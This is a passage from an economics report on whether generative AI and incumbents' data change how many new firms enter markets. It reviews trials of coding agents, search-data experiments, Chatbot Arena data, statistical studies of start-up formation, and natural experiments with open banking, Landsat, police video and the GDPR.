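| METR, survey | Early 2026 | Three times the speed, by respondents' own account | $67,000 | $367,000 |
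| Free programming | Hypothetical | No cost | $0 | $300,000 |

If the gains from autocomplete and from agents multiplied, programming would cost $128,000 and F would be $428,000. The tools of late 2026 probably save more than any of these trials measured. But even if programming were free, F would be $300,000, three times the $100,000 that the example first assumed. To reach $100,000, AI would also have to remove two thirds of the other costs, such as learning the tax rules, finding the first customers and answering their questions.

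Work can also speed up more than it gains in value. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that the value of their work had risen 1.4 to 2 times, well below the rise in speed. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own productivity.

Coding agents may only postpone some of the costs they seem to save. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used coding agents did better on their first task but understood the resulting code less. When they had to extend that code, they did no better than people without agents. The founders would have to extend their code every time the tax rules changed. The agents themselves also cost money. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an extreme case at Meta, where one employee's usage over 30 days could have cost more than $1.4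 million at list prices. A three-person firm would spend a tiny fraction of that, but it would be a new expense.

AI might lower other costs too, such as the cost of hiring a consultant. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya over five months. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for advice over WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, released in 2023. The others received a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

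The average combined a performance improvement of just over 15 percent among owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial with a decline of about 8 percent among those whose businesses had been doing badly. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers attributed the difference to the owner's judgment.

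The comparison of strong and weak businesses uses smaller groups than the main comparison, so the two percentages are less certain than the finding of no average effect. All the participants already had a business. Still, the trial suggests that cheap advice helps some founders much more than others, the reverse of the pattern among Microsoft's programmers. A possible reason is that a programmer finds out quickly whether code runs, whereas a shop owner may need months to learn that a price cut was a mistake. Better models may give better advice, but the owner still has to decide which advice to follow.

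### Common and rare searches

The cleanest way to test whether an incumbent's larger stock of data makes its product better is to change only the amount of data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, did this with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 search terms from German users through its system 12 times, varying the share of its records of past users' clicks from 0.1 to 100 percent while keeping the algorithm and the index of web pages the same. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of these terms at five levels of data, alongside results from Google and Bing, without knowing where each list came from.

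For common search terms, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and by then they were about as good as Google's. For rare terms, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare terms made up 74 percent of all searches, although each came up only about once a week.

An example shows why the two curves differ. Suppose a search engine needs ten searches for a term before it knows which page people want. The most common terms in the sample came up about 72 times a week, so Cliqz would reach ten in a day. A term that comes up once a week would take ten weeks. With ten times as many users, the time needed would fall from a day to a couple of hours for the common term, which hardly anyone would notice, and from ten weeks to one for the rare term. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly for any one search,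 but more data keeps helping with the searches that few people make.

Bookkeeping, like search, probably has both common and rare cases. Every shop pays for electricity, so the founders' software would soon sort those payments as well as the incumbent's. But a payment to a supplier that only a few dozen shops in the country use is like a rare search, and the incumbent may have handled many payments to that supplier before the founders handle one. How much this matters depends on how many payments are rare.

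Klein and colleagues think they understated the value of data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets and because they shrank every count in proportion, which left out the random noise of a small sample. They also describe a trial by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that drew some of its suggestions from the market leader. When the engine lost access to these, the share of its suggestions that users clicked fell by 4.6 percent.

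### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, asked what would happen if a much larger competitor than Cliqz got the leader's data. Microsoft's Bing gave them records for 43,991 search terms that were new to it, and they tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. This part of the work was not an experiment. To separate the effect of data from other changes over a term's life, they counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing its top result. Their estimate of the click rate after n searches is

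click rate = starting rate + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

The table shows what the formula gives for each tenfold increase in n.

| Searches for the term | Extra searches needed | Gain in click rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.0 |

The first nine extra searches help nearly as much as nine thousand later ones. More data continues to help, though, and an engine's disadvantage depends on how many times more data its competitor has. An engine with ten searches for a term is 5.3 points behind one with 10,000. Allcott and colleagues predict that Google's data would raise Bing's click rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, because Bing is already large. An entrant that starts with almost no data would gain more, which fits the larger effects at Cliqz.

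They then tested whether users would care by running a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop computer users, nearly all of whom searched with Google. When the researchers asked one group to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent of its Google users switched to Bing. Of the users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those who switched kept it after the payments ended. Two thirds of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected.

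A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people who had switched. They noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true fall could have been as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues used these estimates to simulate a rule that gives Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks, one of the remedies proposed in the American antitrust case against Google. In the simulation, Google's share of the desktop market stayed at 88.9 percent, and each user gained about one cent a year. If Bing were the default on every browser for two weeks and users then had to choose a search engine, Google's share would fall by about 15 percentage points. The researchers call the data-sharing simulation speculative because the estimates from Bing's records rest on strong assumptions.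 Their participants were also more educated and better paid than American adults overall.

This weakens one step in the deterrence claim. An incumbent's data lowers V, the profit an entrant can expect, only if it improves the product and customers then prefer the better product. In search, data does improve the product, but customers respond only weakly, partly because most people have never tried the alternative. Klein and colleagues argue that sharing data is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient, and the American experiment supports at least the claim that it is not sufficient. Bookkeeping customers might respond more strongly to a better product because mistakes cost them money.

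### More products or a longer history

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's own records, not an experiment, to measure diminishing returns to data in the company's sales forecasts before generative AI. They asked whether forecasts get better when a retailer sells more products or when it has sold each product for longer. In theory both should help, with forecast errors shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, going from 25 to 100 weeks of sales halves the part of the error that comes from a short history, and halving it again takes 400 weeks in total.

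In Amazon's records, a longer history improved the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference. A new retailer with a small range would therefore forecast worse mainly because it had little history, which it could only build up by waiting. If the same were true of bookkeeping, a shop's own records, which it can take to the founders, would matter more than those of other shops. But sorting payments is a different problem from predicting sales, and recognizing an unfamiliar supplier probably does depend on other shops' books.

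### Votes on chatbots

For generative AI, the nearest equivalent of the Cliqz test uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use the resulting ranking to advertise their models, and they also receive many of the requests sent to those models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent.

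The site's rules produced part of this gap. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while others' appeared in as few as 3 percent. A few companies could also test many unreleased versions at once, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When Cohere, the AI developer where many of the paper's authors work, entered three versions instead of one, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. A developer that runs its own model receives every request the site sends to that model, but one whose model runs on someone else's computers may get only a fifth of the data.

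To find out what the data was worth, Singh and colleagues trained the same small Cohere model three times, with the same number of training steps but a different share of examples from the site. A stronger model then judged each version's answers to 500 difficult requests from the site against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the site.

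| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Comparisons won against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the model's rate of success, and most of the gain came from the first 30 percent. But the model did no better on the general test. It had learned to answer the kinds of request that visitors to this site make. Requests also repeat, which helps anyone with recent data. In January 2025, 7.3 percent of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word. Old data loses some of its value, as Halaburda and colleagues assume in their model, because the mix of requests changes. The share in English fell from over 80 percent to nearly half in less than two years.

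This experiment has weaknesses as a test of incumbents' advantage. The total amount of training stayed fixed, so the experiment measures the value of a larger share of relevant examples, not of more examples overall. A model rather than people judged the results, and Cohere competes on the site, so its researchers had an interest in the outcome. Still, the result fits the distinction between training data and usage data. Broad skill came from data that many developers have, and examples from the actual users improved the model at those users' requests. For the founders, this suggests that an open model would do worse than the incumbent's on the odd abbreviations that shopkeepers put on their payments until it had been trained on enough of them.

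### Competitors and time

Experiments on individual workers can't show how much of the saving from a new tool a new firm keeps, because the control group works without the tool, while the founders' competitors have it too. Microsoft, which supplied much of the evidence on coding agents, is itself the incumbent in several software markets. If programming becomes a fifth cheaper for everyone, some of the saving will go to customers as lower prices, and the founders' V will fall along with their F.

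The data studies also hold competitors' behavior fixed. In their simulations, Allcott and colleagues let each search engine's quality change with its data but kept its advertising and design the same. They expect Google would respond to compulsory sharing by defending its lead, which would make the effect even smaller. Klein and colleagues expect the opposite over a longer period, because competitors with better data would have more reason to invest and Google would have to keep up. We can't tell from the Bing data which is right, since nobody changed what Google did.

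Most of the experiments were also short. The Copilot trials lasted between two and eight months, and Allcott and colleagues followed their participants for about two months. A data feedback loop takes longer to have its full effect. When Allcott and colleagues added the loop to their simulations, it increased the effect of other policies by only about 1 percent, because search users responded weakly to quality. The loop would run faster in a market where customers leave after a few mistakes. Cliqz's experiment of April 2020 shows that more data would have improved its results for rare searches, but not how many users this would have won, because the company announced shortly afterwards that it was closing down.

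## Statistical studies of new firms since 2022

Trials of AI tools measure how fast people work, so economists have used tax records, business registers and start-up databases to study whether people start firms. Most use a design called difference-in-differences. They rank industries, product categories or places by how much generative AI could help the people working there, then compare how the entry of new firms changed in the more and less exposed groups after the technology became widely available in late 2022.

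Suppose the exposed industries gained 1,000 new firms a year before the release and 1,320 a year afterwards, while the others went from 1,000 to 1,100. On the same path as the others, the exposed industries would have reached 1,100, so the estimated effect of AI is 1,320 divided by 1,100, or 20 percent more entry. As a regression, this is

log(entry) = industry effect + period effect + AI effect × exposed × after

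where "exposed" and "after" are each 1 or 0. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the period effect removes anything that changed entry everywhere at once.

The comparison measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have kept changing in parallel without it. Researchers can check whether they did so before 2022, but not what would have happened afterwards. The recovery from the pandemic, remote work, higher interest rates and layoffs at technology companies all affected some industries more than others in the same years. The comparison also requires that AI not affect the less exposed group. If AI leads 50 founders to start software firms instead of restaurants, 1,000 new firms in each group become 1,050 and 950, and the estimated increase in entry is 11 percent although the total hasn't changed. If AI raises entry by the same percentage in every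 industry, the estimate is zero.

### How many more firms

Bena and colleagues, who found 20 percent more start-up formation in exposed American industries, measure exposure by what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They use an index published by Anthropic that gives the share of Claude requests in December 2024 that involved each of about 19,000 work tasks. They combine the tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then average the scores in each industry, weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it. Industries that score above the median count as exposed. Software scores near the top, and mining and delivery services near the bottom.

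These requests were made two years after ChatGPT's release, so new firms' use of Claude may have raised the scores of the industries they entered. The effect is probably small, since the ranking largely agrees with two measures that don't use chatbot records.

The 20 percent estimate is based on new single-site firms that Bena and colleagues counted in 286 industries from 2020 to 2024, using Data Axle, a commercial directory of American businesses. Its margin of error runs from about 4 to 47 percent. They also used the Census Bureau's monthly counts of applications for the tax number that employers need. Exposed sectors had about 4 percent more applications than other sectors, and about 6 percent more firms that the Bureau expects to hire staff within two years.

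The gap between the 20 percent and the 4 to 6 percent estimates arises partly because the Census data cover fewer than 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries. But the 20 percent estimate relies on a directory that records about 18,000 new firms a year, by the averages that Bena and colleagues report, while the Census Bureau projects roughly 300,000 new employers. Their regression also gives every industry equal weight, and more than a fifth of its industry-year observations have no new firms. Because the outcome is the logarithm of one plus the count, going from no new firms to one raises it nearly four times as much as going from 1,000 to 1,200. The Census estimate is therefore probably closer to the change in the total number of entrants.

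Other American studies found increases. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation with the same title as a working paper by Marchesi and Tang, reports over 10 percent more firm formation in industries where AI can help with the early work of starting a business. It measures exposure by having language models read handbooks and case studies on entrepreneurship, and checks the results against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found 6 percent more start-ups in exposed markets, where a market is one industry within one state. Their data cover the kind of firm that seeks venture capital.

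The largest estimate comes from Product Hunt, a website where founders present new digital products to early users. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) covers 59,642 first launches from 2020 to mid-2025. It splits 85 product categories by the share of launches hosted on website-building platforms such as Replit, which let people create a site with little or no code. After mid-2022, when GitHub Copilot went on general release, launches rose 42 percent more in the categories that used these platforms most than in the others. The time from a working website to launch also fell 17 percent more in those categories.

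A larger effect is plausible because launching on Product Hunt takes much less commitment than hiring staff, and software is most of the work in these products. But the exposure measure counts launches made after the release as well as before it, so a category where quick, cheap launches became popular for some other reason would also score high. Launches also increased in the low-use categories, so Cao and Bhatia treat the 42 percent as the effect of using AI more, rather than of having access to it.

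*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares neighborhoods in China instead of industries. The study divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometers and mapped more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. A cell counts as exposed if it was home to the owner of at least one AI patent filed between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, exposed cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in China, assuming AI did not change the number of new firms in the other cells.

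When Cai and colleagues replaced AI patents with other patents, the effect mostly vanished, so it doesn't simply reflect how inventive a neighborhood is. The original result held when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Comparing cells within a city also removes the effect of any citywide subsidy, but not of a subsidy aimed only at the city's AI district.

### Remote work, recovery and layoffs

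Most of Bena and colleagues' robustness tests replace one measure of exposure with another. Microsoft's records of how people use its Copilot chatbot give similar results, and so do Claude conversations from August 2025. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on who uses Claude, but something besides AI could still have favored the same industries.

They tested whether recovery in industries hit hard by the pandemic could explain the effect. They grouped industries by how many firms closed in 2020 and 2021 and let each group follow its own trend, and the estimates did not change. Starting the sample in 2021 made the effect larger.

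Remote work is harder to rule out. Generative AI mostly helps with computer work, which people can also do from home, and the pandemic made running a business from home more common. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026), a preliminary paper that follows the Census applications to March 2026, reports a correlation of 0.91 across 19 sectors between AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do remotely. With so few sectors and so high a correlation, the data can't separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

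AI exposure and remote-work capacity differ a little more across 82 narrower industries, and remote-work capacity predicts entry better. On its own, AI exposure explains 25 percent of the variation in how fast applications grew, while remote-work capacity explains 36 percent. When both are in the regression, remote-work capacity still has a large effect, but Gallacher could not distinguish the effect of AI exposure from zero.

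Gallacher argues that the capacity for remote work is almost a by-product of exposure to AI, so controlling for it removes part of AI's effect. The timing gives this argument some support. Applications in exposed and less exposed sectors moved together in the two years before ChatGPT. A gap opened in early 2023, faded, came back in spring 2024 and widened until March 2026. By 2024 the shift to remote work was several years old, while AI tools were still improving quickly. But the late gap could have other causes, and Gallacher's estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is not distinguishable from zero. If AI's effect did grow as this timing suggests, the firm counts of Bena and colleagues and the registrations of Cai and colleagues, which end in 2024, miss the years when it was strongest.

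AI could also increase entry by putting people out of work. Bena and colleagues describe a study by Bao, Lou and Sun (2025) of the technology sector, where generative AI may have pushed people who lost their jobs into starting firms. Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner (2024) call this necessity entrepreneurship in their survey of earlier research, *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship*. They conclude that AI designed to automate jobs tends to increase it, while AI that changes jobs without eliminating them leads more people to start firms because they see an opportunity.

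The number of new firms can rise even if no barrier to entry has fallen. A person who leaves a job to start a firm gives up a salary, so entry is worthwhile only if the expected profit, V, exceeds the fixed cost, F, plus that salary. Someone who has lost their job has no salary to give up, so job losses can increase entry even if F hasn't fallen and V hasn't risen.

The available evidence suggests that people are starting firms more out of opportunity than necessity. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries had become more likely to come from fast-growing employers, but no more likely to come from shrinking ones. They also did not take larger pay cuts than before. Gupta and colleagues followed workers who left exposed start-ups after ChatGPT's release. Many spent months without work or moved to lower-paid jobs, but they were no more likely than before to become founders.

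However, both studies rely on LinkedIn profiles and start-up databases. Bena and colleagues could match founders for only about a third of their start-ups. A laid-off copywriter who registers as a freelancer would appear in the Census applications but probably not in these data. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, an early summary of Marchesi and Tang's project, found that workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to move into self-employment, which fits either explanation.

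### Smaller firms built on other firms' models

The new firms are small. Bena and colleagues found that the increase came entirely from firms that started with fewer employees than their industry's median. Start-ups in exposed categories had about 1.1 fewer employees at the end of their first year, compared with an average of 4.6. In China, registrations of firms with less than 1 million yuan of capital (about $140,000) rose in exposed cells, while registrations of larger firms fell. New firms there also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. Gallacher found that total applications in the United States rose after 2024, while applications from firms planning to pay wages declined.

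Bena and colleagues nevertheless report 7 percent more employment in exposed industries among firms up to a year old. This is the least certain of their main results, with a margin of error from a fall of 1 percent to a rise of 17 percent. It also doesn't match the other two, since 20 percent more firms, each a quarter smaller, would reduce total employment by a tenth. The three figures can't be combined because they come from databases that cover different firms. Gupta and colleagues counted older start-ups as well as new ones and found that jobs in new start-ups roughly offset those lost in existing ones.

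Entry also spread out geographically. In exposed industries, it rose by about 25 percent outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, and did not change in those three. It fell by about 14 percent in the counties that had specialized most in the industry before 2023. Founders may therefore need nearby investors and specialists less than before. Some may also have started firms at home that they would otherwise have started in a hub.

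Cao and Bhatia found that launches increased about twice as much among founders without managerial experience or a business degree as among those with either. A technical background made no difference to the increase. This is a little surprising, since companies often market AI coding tools as a replacement for a technical co-founder.

Bena and colleagues also used AI systems to search company websites and other public sources, to separate start-ups whose product depends on generative AI from those that only use it in their own work. Among start-ups founded in 2023 or later with enough information to classify, 43 percent sold a product that depends on generative AI. Lower costs are therefore only part of the explanation for the new entry, because some of these firms entered markets that did not exist before, where no incumbent has ten years of records.

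Only 1.3 percent of the start-ups with AI products build core models, infrastructure or data layers, and about 95 percent depend highly or moderately on outside AI models. The increase in entry has therefore been in the application market. These start-ups are customers of the few firms in the model market, so their prospects depend on those firms' prices and terms.

### Which firms grow

A count of new firms doesn't distinguish one that closes after six months from one that takes a tenth of the market. Venture capital is one sign of promise, though most successful businesses never raise any. Cao and Bhatia found that the average venture's chance of raising venture capital did not change measurably in high-use categories. If launches rose 42 percent and that chance stayed the same, funded ventures would rise by about 42 percent too, so the extra launches don't appear to be mostly weak ones.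 The chance did change for some founders, rising about 1.4 percentage points relative to other founders for those whose last job was in computing and falling about 2.9 for those whose last job was in management.

There is less evidence on survival. Marchesi and Tang's early summary, covering the period to September 2023, found that firms in exposed industries closed at the same rate as before. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship*, the later dissertation, found that new firms in industries suited to AI were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. It attributes the increase in entry to cheaper experimentation, because entry rose most where founders need to try many ideas. Cheaper experimentation would benefit high-ability founders most. The oldest of these firms were still only about three years old in late 2025, so these results describe only early survival.

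Start-ups that already existed when ChatGPT appeared also benefited. Gupta and colleagues tracked 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. Compared with a start-up with no tasks that AI could do, one whose tasks were all exposed cut its staff by about 7.5 percent, and a typical one by about 3 percent. Exposed start-ups also became about 20 percent more likely to reach the top quarter of sales and 21 percent more likely to raise venture capital. These firms had between one and four years to collect customers and records before the new entrants arrived, so new entrants would have to compete with them as well as with older incumbents.

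The main evidence on large firms predates generative AI. Babina and colleagues (2024) found that American companies that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by introducing more new products. They found that this growth was concentrated among companies that were already large. Cai and colleagues contrast this with their own finding and suggest that generative AI may reduce concentration.

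Both findings can be true, because the number of firms in a market doesn't determine their market shares. Suppose an incumbent sells $500 million a year and its competitors together sell another $500 million. If a hundred new firms enter, each selling $50,000 a year, and the incumbent's sales grow by 5 percent while its existing competitors' sales stay the same, the incumbent's share rises from 50 to about 51 percent. To show that generative AI makes markets less concentrated, researchers would need sales figures for entrants and incumbents in the same market, and none of these studies of entry reports them.

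In an older study, Bessen and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI start-ups and found that those with proprietary training data were more likely to have raised venture capital. This fits the idea that data improves a start-up's prospects, although investors' money may also have paid for some of the data. The studies of entry since ChatGPT's release record what founders did before, where they live and how many people they hire, but not what data they hold.

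### Industries where incumbents hold the data

Norbäck and Persson's model predicts fewer but more novel entrants where machine learning relies on data that incumbents keep private. The studies above don't test this directly, because they group industries or places by exposure to AI rather than by who holds the data, but some of their results are still relevant.

In the earlier worked example, stronger AI cut an entrant's chance of success from 44 to 26 percent when the incumbent held a large stock of mostly private data, and left it at about 60 percent when there was no past data. If incumbents held large private data leads in the industries that suit AI best, new firms there should fail more often. The dissertation finds that they survive more often, which suggests that the average entrant there isn't facing a large data lead. But survival is a looser standard than success in the model,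 where an entrant either brings a better product to market or leaves. And survival could rise because different people are founding firms, even if incumbents' data advantage stayed the same.

Gallacher's regression predicts the growth in applications between October 2022 and March 2026 from a sector's exposure to AI. The table applies it to the six most exposed sectors and uses sector figures for a rough comparison.

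| Sector | AI exposure index | Growth predicted by the line | Actual growth | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 44% | 7% | −37 |
| Professional and technical services | 1.71 | 39% | 46% | +7 |
| Management of companies | 1.70 | 39% | 95% | +56 |
| Education | 1.34 | 33% | 29% | −4 |
| Information | 1.11 | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | 22% | 32% | +10 |

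Finance is the most exposed sector and had the weakest growth of the six. Banks and insurers also hold long private records of payments, loans and claims, so the weak growth fits the deterrence claim. Other factors could also explain it, since many financial firms need licenses and large capital reserves, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Health care also has extensive private records, but its applications grew more than the line predicts, perhaps because many new firms there are small practices and care services that don't compete on data. The management sector, with the largest excess, had only about 3,200 applications in October 2022. Six sectors are too few to settle the question, but the large shortfall in finance is a reason to test it with finer data.

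Such a test would add one term to the regression:

data effect × exposed × after × concentrated

where "concentrated" is 1 for industries in which a few firms hold most of the useful records. A negative data effect would mean that AI brings in fewer firms where data is concentrated. For the deterrence claim to hold there, the data effect would have to be larger than the AI effect, so that entry fell.

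Unless a study estimates the effect of AI separately for industries with concentrated data, the average effect can hide a fall in entry there. Suppose half of the exposed industries have concentrated data and entry rises 20 percent on average. Entry might have risen 30 percent where data is scattered and 10 percent where it is concentrated, in which case concentrated data would only have weakened the benefit of AI. But the average would be the same if entry had risen 50 percent in the first group and fallen 10 percent in the second, and AI would then have deterred entry in half of the exposed industries.

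Data concentration is hard to measure because official industry codes group together firms that face very different levels of it. A new bookkeeping software company and a new video game studio would both count as software publishers, though only the bookkeeping company faces a competitor with ten years of customers' ledgers. Researchers would need to know, for much narrower markets, how many firms hold useful records and whether customers can take their own records with them when they leave.

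The novelty half of the prediction is just as hard to test with these data. The rising share of start-ups that sell AI products shows that many entrants offer something new, but the share rose most in industries exposed to AI, and nobody has compared it between industries where data are private and industries where data are widely available. It also measures whether a product uses generative AI, not how much it improves on incumbents' products. A tenth chatbot for writing marketing emails would count the same as the founders' planned product that files a shop's taxes unaided.

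## What happened when laws opened or restricted data

Governments have sometimes changed who may use certain data, usually for reasons unrelated to how many firms were about to enter the market. These changes are a more direct test of whether an incumbent's records keep competitors out than counts of new firms since 2022, but most of the changes came before ChatGPT.

### Bank records

A bank sees its customers' wages, bills and late payments, while a competing lender sees little more than a credit score. Suppose half of a town's borrowers cost a lender $200 each and the other half cost $1,000, and only their bank can tell them apart. If a new lender charges everyone the average, $600, the bank can profitably offer the low-cost borrowers less. The new lender is left with the high-cost borrowers, losing $400 on each. Its V is then negative, so no cut in F would make entry worthwhile.

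Open banking rules let customers share their transaction records with other firms. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, counted 49 countries that had adopted such rules by October 2021. They measured entry by venture capital investment in fintechs, start-ups that offer financial services through software. They followed 21 countries from 2011 to 2021 and compared those that had adopted the rules with others in the same region that had not yet.

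After a country adopted open banking rules, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36 percent and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, Babina and colleagues estimate an extra 7 deals a year on top of 19, and an extra $125 million on top of $89 million. Investment had followed similar paths across countries before the rules. It did not rise for start-ups dealing in cryptocurrency and other digital assets, which have little use for bank records, so a general boom in financial start-ups probably does not explain the increase. But about half of the 21 countries belong to the European Union, which legislated for its members together, so the result rests on fairly few separate decisions.

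Britain offers a cleaner comparison because it required its nine largest banks to share account data only for business customers with sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues studied firms with sales between £10 million and £40 million. Those below the limit became 1.5 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender, and the average rate was 5.3 percent. Most of the additional lenders were not banks, and the gain went mainly to firms that had borrowed before.

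These results are the best evidence that exclusive records can deter entry. However, a lender mainly needs the records of the person asking for the loan. The bookkeeping founders can already get a new customer's own books but lack other shops' books. A rule like open banking would give them those only as more shops agreed to share. Fintech deals rose more in countries where people trusted fintechs with their data, which suggests that willingness to share matters in banking too, but this result is only marginally significant.

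### Satellite maps and gold

Governments can also create data and give it to everyone. NASA designed its Landsat satellites with agriculture in mind, but geologists could use the images to look for signs of gold. Cloud cover and technical failures delayed usable images of some regions by years. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) divided the Earth into 9,493 blocks and used these delays to compare blocks Landsat had already mapped with those it had not.

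Companies were almost twice as likely to report a new gold discovery in mapped blocks. Discoveries by small exploration companies rose by a factor of 5.8, and those by large established ones by a factor of 1.7. Small companies made about one discovery in ten before the program, so ten discoveries would have become about 21, about six of them by small companies. In the published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, small companies' share rises from about 10 to 25 percent.

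Small companies often could not afford the aerial photographs and ground surveys that large companies could often pay for. Landsat gave small companies a substitute, though the large companies found more gold too. This fits the worked example based on Norbäck and Persson's model, in which public data helps the entrant even though the incumbent gets the same data.

Nagaraj found that where regulation was uncertain and politics unstable, large companies made more discoveries after mapping but small ones did not. Free data may similarly do little for founders who lack money, customers or other things they need.

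The closest equivalent to public satellite images in generative AI is public training text, or an open model trained on it. The comparison is limited because finding gold doesn't improve a company's next satellite image, so the small exploration companies had no data feedback loop to overcome. A government also can't reproduce ten years of private ledgers the way it can photograph land.

### Police video in China

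Chinese companies that sell facial recognition software to the police can gain access to government video. Police agencies differ in how much surveillance video they can collect, so some contracts come with far more data than others. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared the two kinds of contract to separate the value of the data from the value of having the government as a customer.

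Beraja and colleagues report that companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, and more government software, than companies with data-scarce ones. Data collected for one purpose can therefore help a company build products for another. This puts the bookkeeping founders at a disadvantage, because the incumbent could use the ledgers it keeps for sorting payments to develop software that files taxes or predicts cash shortages.

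The comparison includes only companies that won contracts, so it is evidence that data helps the firms that have it, but not that a lack of data keeps others out. A government that gives data to selected companies may create new incumbents. Beraja and colleagues also warn that a surveillance state's demand for AI can distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and infringe on civil liberties.

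### Europe's privacy regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, requires firms to protect personal data and gives people rights over how firms use it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals in European start-ups with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports that European start-ups completed fewer deals and raised less money after May 2018. The effect was strongest for firms that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

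A Data Catalyst Institute press release on PR Newswire reports that the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1 percent and the average amount per deal by 33.8 percent. Together, these declines would mean total investment fell by about half. The release uses the findings to argue against restricting the flow of data, and Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst for the original research. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) disclose the same support in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

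The comparison may also overstate the loss. If the law led investors to move deals from Europe to America, each move would lower the European count and raise the American one. Founders who switch industries distort the studies of entry since 2022 in the same way.

The largest reported effects are on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduces consumer surplus by about a third in the long run. The remaining apps were less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

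Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. The lack of a control group also weakens the estimate for new apps, because nobody knows how many would have appeared without the law. Counting apps is also different from counting firms, because one developer can publish dozens of apps.

Even if these estimates are right, they don't isolate the effect of data. The GDPR restricted what firms could collect, but it also made them rewrite their software, ask for permission and handle requests to correct or erase records. A fall in entry could therefore come from a higher F as easily as from a lower V. Open banking is a better test of the effect of data, because it changed who could see the records and put most of the work of sharing on the banks.

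### Why a privacy law can help firms that already have data

Privacy rules apply to both new and established firms, but may cost established firms less per customer. If compliance costs any bookkeeping firm $50,000 a year, an incumbent with 200,000 customers pays 25 cents per customer, while a startup with 500 customers pays $100 per customer.

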